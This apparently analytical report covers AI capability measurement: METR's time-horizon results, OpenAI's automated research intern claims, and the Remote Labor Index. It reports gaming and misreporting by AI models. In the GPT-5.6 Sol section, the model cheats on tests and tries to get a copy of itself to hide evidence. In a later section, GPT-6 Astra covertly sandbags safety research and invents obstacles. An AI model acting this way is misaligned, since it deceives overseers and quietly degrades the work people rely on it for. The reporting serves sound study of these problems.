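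The larger suite narrowed the margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. It also changed the estimates, although the models were the same. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the change came from the choice of tasks and random variation in the runs, and a smaller part came from new testing software. Anyone comparing two horizons should therefore check that they come from the same suite.

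METR treats the human times for its tasks as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some professionals fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest.

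A systematic error would have a larger effect. If METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The growth rate is much less sensitive, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the ratio between them. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. The main remaining worry is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the growth rate.

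### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but got three very different numbers because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

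| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

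Each treatment has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably wrong for some of them. Counting it as success credits Sol for getting hold of the answer rather than working it out. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

The estimates are so far apart because of the curve's shape. If Sol's curve falls as slowly as the February curve for Opus 4.6, raising its success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 84% lifts its horizon from 11.3 hours to 270 hours. In a suite with few long tasks, the success rate can easily shift that much when reviewers change their minds about some of the runs.

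METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge a model, but it meant the horizon no longer provided a separate check on OpenAI's own results.

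The terms of the evaluation also limited its independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the review was meant to protect confidential information. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

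The 11.3-hour figure is probably the most useful of the three for a customer, because someone who pays for a working booking system and gets code written to satisfy the tests would count that as a failure. The cheating also matters apart from its effect on the score, because a model that cheats in a test may also cheat in someone's code.

METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had noticed incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence, and told METR about them. METR reasons that monitoring that catches these incidents would probably catch worse behaviour too. It would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

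### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's first chart showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR has since calculated the doubling time over shorter periods and on the larger suite, with quite different results:

| Models and suite | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
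| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

Progress has been faster since 2024 on both suites. But changing the tasks also has a large effect on the measured rate, mainly because the new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that it selected them without rigid criteria. The newest figures cover only a short period, so they are weaker evidence about the next few years than their precision suggests.

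In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative.

### The update of 20 November 2026

In November, METR published a new version of its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its other main conclusion is that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure. The update covers public models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. It adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

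Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the longest horizons have reached about a working week for recent models including GPT-6 Astra, and that they double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

A week is what one would expect from the earlier results. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, and at that rate of growth, 12 hours would become about 46 over that time. A week also puts Astra around the top of the range that Cotra had considered likely for the end of 2026.

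It is unclear whether the new rate is a speed-up. METR's original chart had a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives it as four months, which is closer to METR's later estimate for models since 2023. The new figure of 3.6 months is slightly faster than that, but slower than the 89 days (about three months) that METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The safest reading is that growth is still exponential and much faster than it was before 2024.

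Longer tasks were badly needed, but the human times for them are more of a guess. METR had already estimated, rather than measured, most of the times for tasks over eight hours, and timing four people on a single week-long task would take 160 hours. A horizon of "about a work week" is therefore a rough estimate. Even for Opus 4.6, which had a much shorter horizon, the interval ran from less than half the estimate to more than five times it.

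Longer tasks may also break the pattern the formula relies on. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nothing guarantees that difficulty will keep rising in the same way beyond 30 hours. Tasks of 50 and 200 hours might be about equally hard for AI, as tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were. A model could then go from a 50-hour horizon to a 200-hour one with little real improvement.

Besides the longer tasks, METR tested judgement. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

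The first result is striking because a model that can do a week of programming can write the code for an evaluation. But designing one also requires deciding what is worth measuring, predicting how a model might get around the test, and recognising when a high score would be meaningless. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so being useful to them is a demanding standard that many human newcomers' designs would probably fail too. The result shows that the models can't yet replace those specialists at this job, not that they have no judgement.

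The way companies train models plausibly explains the difference between the two kinds of task. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and it works best where a program can check those results immediately, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody can write a quick check for whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The tasks used to measure the time horizon are mostly ones a program can score, so they test models where training has helped most.

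Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, according to Newsroom America. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two exercises are a small sample, and neither gives the length of task an agent can finish in hours, which could be compared with a working week.

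### What success half the time is worth

The most common objection to the 50% horizon is that nobody would keep an employee who failed at half of their work. One model had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, but only about an hour at 80%. A customer who sees only the 12-hour figure could easily assume, wrongly, that they can hand over a day's work and get it back finished.

METR replies that it can't properly measure horizons at much higher success rates. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people on them. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of methods and on any broken tasks. METR also says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

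The practical half of this reply is convincing, as the nine-second estimate for Opus 4.6 at 99% reliability shows. The second half is more helpful for forecasting AI progress than for using an agent today, because two horizons can grow at the same rate and stay far apart. In February, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 3.8 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would take almost 14 months to do at 80% what they can now do at 50%. Using the 95% estimate, which is much less certain, the delay would be about 29 months.

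Success half the time can still be worth paying for if checking is cheap. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, checking its work takes $c$ hours, and the person redoes every failure from the beginning. The average time the person spends is $c + (1-p)T$, which is less than $T$ only if

$$c < pT.$$

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, and the person does the task themselves when it fails, using the agent saves time on average as long as checking its work takes under six hours. With a two-hour check, the person spends an average of eight hours instead of twelve. This assumes the check catches every mistake, which is realistic for a program with thorough tests but much less so for a market analysis. If a mistake does serious harm before anyone notices it, the harm may outweigh the time saved.

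An agent can also succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks they studied, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's formula would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

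This is fairly good news for users, because a company that gives an agent the same kind of job every week can find out whether the agent nearly always does it well. But when the agent fails, simply running it again often won't fix the problem.

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They have clear goals and need no knowledge of a company's history or conversations with colleagues, so a higher success rate on them would not settle how well an agent does ordinary work. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In some areas, the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will manage it, as METR found with understanding videos.

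The writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes extrapolations of METR's chart badly misleading about real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI computed from its internal work when he compares the same models, and 133 times as long when he uses the best models available on 1 September.

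Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The long horizons in Naam's comparison come from converting scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, not from METR's measurements. The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. Doubling METR's February estimate of about an hour for Opus 4.6 every 3.6 months gives about four hours instead. That reduces the larger ratio from 133 to about 20, which is still a very large difference between a benchmark and a company's own work.

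## OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents finish the jobs its own researchers give them, which are closer to ordinary work than METR's test tasks. The figures bear on a public target from an October 2025 livestream. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said then that it was "plausible" the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information attributes the same two dates to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

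OpenAI wants such a system partly because it could help build the next one. This process, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

On 6 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

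The wording had changed a little since March, when Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks of the same length. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a small model better. An autonomous intern would write the filter, train models with and without it, compare them and report the answer. Under the September definition, the researcher could fix the filter on the first day and point out an unfair comparison on the second, and the agent would still qualify. This makes the target a good deal easier to reach, though it isn't necessarily a retreat, since human interns have supervisors too and Altman's original word was "assistant".

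In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Pachocki was more worried. In an essay published the same weekend as the announcement, he asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### The evidence offered in September

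Much of the September report is about how heavily researchers use agents, where "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. Heavy use suggests that researchers find agents worth running, though they presumably don't pay for them.

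Researchers now ask each other for less help, which is a more convincing sign. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Agents are evidently good at troubleshooting, which is valuable but much less than carrying out a project that lasts several days.

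OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communicating the findings. Code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Counting tokens probably understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take only a sentence, far fewer tokens than the project's code.

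The report's estimate of how often agents succeed bears most directly on the claim. According to the LessWrong discussion of the report, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. It counted only tasks with some evidence of how they had turned out, presumably such as a passing test or a change that a colleague accepted. OpenAI excluded uncertain cases, and left points off its chart if they were based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

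Success rates generally rose over those months in several of the length groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention during the previous six months. Those are the longest tasks whose results OpenAI discusses in its main text, and a task of a few days is three or four times as long. The data also stopped in July, more than a month before Astra's release. These results were therefore weak support for a claim about multi-day tasks in September.

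### The November figures

On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), this one subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It focuses on tasks that agents finish without human intervention, a much stricter standard. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

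OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so these numbers and the September ones don't form a single trend. The basic inputs are similar, though. Task length and outcome are both estimates, and nobody timed a person doing the same task.

The meaning of "without intervention" also matters a lot. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) paraphrases it as "without anyone stepping in", but people step in for different reasons. In the duplicate-documents project, a researcher might correct a broken filter, answer a reasonable question about which model to train, or get impatient and take over. Only the first clearly shows the agent failing. An agent that asks a sensible question could look worse on this measure than one that guesses correctly.

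The rates differed widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. This difference is plausible because a training run that is going wrong usually produces signals that an agent can look up, whereas serving code has to be correct, run fast and fit into a large existing system.

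TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". This is a misreading, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent completed with someone's help, and the September data suggest that such tasks are common.

### What researchers choose to hand over

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate an improvement in the agents. The effect could be large. Imagine that researchers delegated only the two kinds of work just mentioned, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring made up a share $w$ of the tasks, the overall success rate would be

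$$0.79w + 0.25(1-w) = 0.25 + 0.54w.$$

Raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 50% would lift the overall rate from about 30% to 52%, even if the agents did not change. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported.

Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale, since monitoring was one of the categories that grew most between January and August. But researchers also delegated more high-level and long tasks over the same period, which would lower the success rate. People tend to give a capable assistant harder work, and if they did so here, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

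A fixed task removes this problem. Two METR researchers used one in a small pilot in November. They randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

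That is better evidence of improvement than a success rate on the tasks people chose to delegate, because nobody could choose an easier job for the better model. But it covers a single task with an obvious score, and it compares one model with another rather than with using no model. OpenAI could run a similar experiment by giving old and new agents the same sample of real requests.

### More agents, and perhaps more discoveries

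Use of agents grew sharply during the autumn. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, four times the mid-August figure, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. These are list prices, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, up from 3.1 in August. Spending rose faster than running time, so some of the increase in spending probably came from more expensive models or from agents using more tokens per hour, and OpenAI lists both kinds of explanation.

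On LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' token use had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 treats this as evidence against the idea that AI is doubling the speed of research.

The levelling out is awkward for OpenAI's account, but limited computing power could explain it. Experiments need chips, and a researcher with ten agents doesn't get ten times as many. OpenAI had warned in September that compute limits progress and might matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Researchers could also use agents to choose better experiments or to discard bad ones before running them, and neither would show up in the count. Lines of code are even harder to interpret, as Cursor's enormous browser showed.

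OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median respondent would trade away 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and 60% of the team with agents is worth the same as the full team without them, then agents multiply each person's output by

$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.7.$$

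This is a guess about a hypothetical trade, made by people who use agents every day and may overrate them. They might also be thinking about which colleagues they would lose. Still, 1.7 is a far more believable estimate of the benefit than the elevenfold rise in running time, also in the November report.

METR found similar evidence in Anthropic's internal data. The company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

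That is a lot to conclude from one company's data. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Faster progress on benchmarks also doesn't necessarily mean equally fast progress on research with vaguer goals. But Grendel1209's inference from the flat experiment count is no stronger. A speed-up of somewhat less than twofold at both companies would fit nearly everything either has published.

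### What researchers complained about

The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed were less enthusiastic than one might expect from the spending figures. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning output that looks finished but is of poor quality. In code, slop might be a filter that runs without errors but contains three copies of the same function, which the next person has to untangle. Slop can be worse in analysis. If an agent trains the model with duplicates for longer than the one without, and reports that duplicates help, its conclusion will be wrong even though the chart looks fine.

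A check that tests only whether the code ran could count both as successes. OpenAI's classifier may test for more than that, but some faults are discovered only weeks later, when somebody builds on the result. The measured success rate is therefore probably somewhat too high for tasks that end in an analysis.

OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and according to the interviews, people had come up with them. By GPT-6.2 Astra, Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. These are recollections, and it's hard to divide the credit for an idea from a long exchange with an agent. Even so, the recollections are more relevant to whether AI can do research than another count of tokens.

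### Naam's twelve minutes

The November data are also part of Naam's case against extrapolating METR's chart to real work, along with Google figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the technical summary published with the model. He estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal reports the OpenAI figure as an adjusted 16 minutes.

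A rough calculation shows that numbers like these do follow from OpenAI's data. Take the middle of each group on a doubling scale, which is about 170 minutes for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 340 for the four-to-eight-hour ones. With METR's formula, the October rates of 46% and 35% give a slope of

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.459,$$

and the 80% horizon is then

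$$t_{80} = \frac{170}{2^{(\ln 4 + 0.160)/0.459}} \approx 16\ \text{minutes}.$$

The same calculation for March makes a comparison over time possible:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result depends heavily on the choice of 80%. At 50%, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. At 80%, there was almost no growth. Naam also reports very slow growth from June to October and concludes that the forecasts are getting further from reality.

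His conclusion about growth is much weaker than it looks, because the 80% figure lies far outside the range of these two groups. If the October rates had been 48% and 33%, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes, but with 44% and 37% it would be under 4 minutes. Changes of two points, which a different classifier might easily produce, move the horizon almost tenfold. Results for shorter tasks would help estimate the curve more precisely, provided they were classified accurately.

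The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, which may not hold for real requests. A researcher may ask for something impossible, leave out a fact the agent needs, or step in out of habit. If one task in five counted as a failure for such reasons, whatever its length, no agent could get above 80%. On the remaining tasks, the October success rates would be 57.5% and 43.75%, which puts the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. Critics raised the point about impossible tasks with Naam, who lists it in an addendum to his post. They also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied.

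The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, so a task it rates at two hours might take OpenAI's own engineer 30 minutes. Some of the apparent gap therefore comes from how time is measured. But researchers are unlikely to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, which makes the internal results look better than they would on a random sample of the work.

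Naam's ratios also depend on the horizons he converted from benchmark scores, which are longer than METR's own measurements support. Two of his other ratios, 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google, compare the internal data with AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, so they test that scenario's forecasts rather than METR's measurements.

His main point still holds. METR's 50% horizon for Astra was reportedly about a working week, or 40 hours, while the October data imply a little over two hours at OpenAI. This gap of about 18 times doesn't depend on extrapolating to 80%. According to Faisal, OpenAI itself accepts that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easily checked ones in METR's original suite. Google's data lead to a similar figure, which is mildly reassuring, although Naam made both estimates and any flaw in his method would affect both.

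The dispute over minutes doesn't matter to anyone deciding what to delegate. An agent that completes a three-hour job on its own in slightly less than half of its attempts is useful only to people who can check the result quickly.

### Worse work on safety research

All of these estimates assume that the agent is trying. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra was sometimes not trying. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research into making models more capable, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. It didn't tell anyone it was doing less. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

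The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research involves building something unpleasant in order to study it, such as a model trained to evade the systems that monitor it. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. A refusal would have delayed the researcher by a few minutes, whereas a made-up obstacle could lead them to abandon a good idea because the agent had apparently shown that it doesn't work.

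OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The result undermines one of the main reasons OpenAI gives for building an automated researcher, which is that the same system could work on alignment and safety. It doesn't show that Astra underperforms on all safety work, and the success rates were low under both descriptions. The timing is also bad, because EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked.

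The finding also makes the November success rates harder to interpret. If an agent gives up on a job and blames a technical problem, a classifier can correctly record a failure, but people may still misjudge what the agent can do. An intern who quietly did worse work on projects they disliked would be a problem for a supervisor even if their average performance was good.

### Judging the claim by its own definition

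OpenAI has probably met its target as it defined it. The definition requires well-defined tasks, allows human direction, and requires only that the system "can" carry out work that would take a few days, with no minimum success rate. Extending the October curve to a task of three working days gives a success rate of about 17% without intervention, and the rate with a researcher's help should be higher. METR's week-long horizon for Astra is better evidence, because METR's tasks are well defined in the way the definition requires, but that result came out more than two months after OpenAI made the claim.

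The October results don't support the older phrase, an "autonomous" intern. Agents finished only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so they still failed or needed someone to step in on most jobs of even a single day. A research manager who read the September announcement and expected an agent to complete a three-day project alone would usually be disappointed.

"Well-defined" tasks also leave out much of what makes research difficult. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily verified answers don't require agents to pick promising hypotheses, abandon dead ends and try unusual approaches when nobody can immediately tell whether they have worked. The duplicate-documents project is well defined because somebody has already decided that duplicates are worth investigating. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to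 pursue.

That will matter more for the March 2028 target. OpenAI describes its automated researcher as a system that can work under human supervision "to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Almost any useful tool could be said to do that. If OpenAI wants outsiders to judge whether it has succeeded, it should state beforehand how long the tasks will be, what share the system must finish, and how much human help counts as supervision.

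## Paid freelance work as a test

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on jobs that freelancers had already finished, mostly for paying clients. An agent gets the same brief as the freelancer and succeeds if a reasonable client would accept the result. OpenAI, by contrast, has its own researchers choose the jobs for its agents and counts the successes itself. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI companies, launched the RLI in October 2025. Scale AI says they chose freelance work because each project is complete in itself, with a clear brief, a price and a finished product.

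### Where the projects came from

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs each. The team added some projects from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 240. It keeps 230 of these private so that companies can't train models on them.

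The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The professionals reported these figures themselves, and some of the prices are estimates of a fair charge rather than what a client paid.

The benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture are among the largest. The omissions affect the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. They also dropped work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which would probably have been hard for an agent. A score of 20% on the RLI therefore doesn't mean that an agent could take over a fifth of freelance work.

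The team kept only projects that the professionals had completed successfully, so the professionals would automatically score 100%. A second freelancer working from the same brief would presumably also fail sometimes, especially if, like the agents, they weren't allowed to ask questions.

### One flat, from brief to verdict

One of the projects is to redesign a flat. The agent receives a scanned floor plan in metric units, a close-up of the bathroom plan, photographs of the site and some extra measurements. The client wants three designs for the bathroom, with a wall-hung toilet in the marked position, each with at least three realistic views, a sheet of materials and the 3D model used to produce the views. The client also wants six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, detailed plans for the best one (lighting, sockets, floor finishes, toilet installation) and a clean digital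 tracing of the original plan.

The agent also gets a list of the file formats the evaluators' software can open. It then works alone until it hands in its files.

A trained evaluator reads the brief, looks through the professional's version and then opens the agent's. The agent's work gets one of three ratings: worse than the professional's and unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good and acceptable, or better. An evaluator who finds a fatal flaw can stop there, but must forgive small faults if the professional's work has similar ones. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is rated at least as good as the professional's.

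The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, describes how newer models handled this brief. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and didn't match its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Of the three AI models tested, Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model, but its work still wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

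### How the first agents failed

Manus, a general-purpose agent made by Butterfly Effect, did best at launch, completing six projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper work.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons in roughly 400 evaluations:

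| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Parts that didn't match each other | 14.8% |

A deliverable could have several of these problems. Some agents submitted childlike drawings made of simple shapes, or a web game that worked but looked amateurish. Others submitted eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Fixing the drawings might take more artistic skill, but anyone who opened the video would have noticed that it was too short. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, particularly when they had to look at it or play it.

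The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and built an interactive chart. Manus produced two acceptable Halloween advertisements for a food company's sale.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds when nearly everything fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree at a rate of

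$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 94\%.$$

The extra checks are better evidence. The team reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two authors regraded 50 random comparisons and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful failure rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, Manus's true score would have been about 8%, which is still poor.

### From 6 projects to 99

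All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which makes the rise easier to picture.

| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
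| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, so Fable 5 presumably later passed three of the remaining 22 projects.

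The July scores came from a much better set-up. At launch, a project cost an average of $2.34 in model use and never more than $30, and some of the agents had a default time limit of an hour. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours and $50 a project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It ran each model in its own company's coding harness, on a machine with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to play a demanding client. This agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved it or the budget ran out.

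A critic like that should catch an eight-second video. The Center found that the critic improved results but didn't rerun the 2025 models with it, so we don't know how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models. Some of it clearly did, because Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same set-up, though with three times the budget.

The jump to 41.3% is harder to account for. The score comes from Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2, which also lists scores for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Astra. With 240 projects, a score near 40% has a standard error of about three points, so luck can't explain a 20-point lead over every other model.

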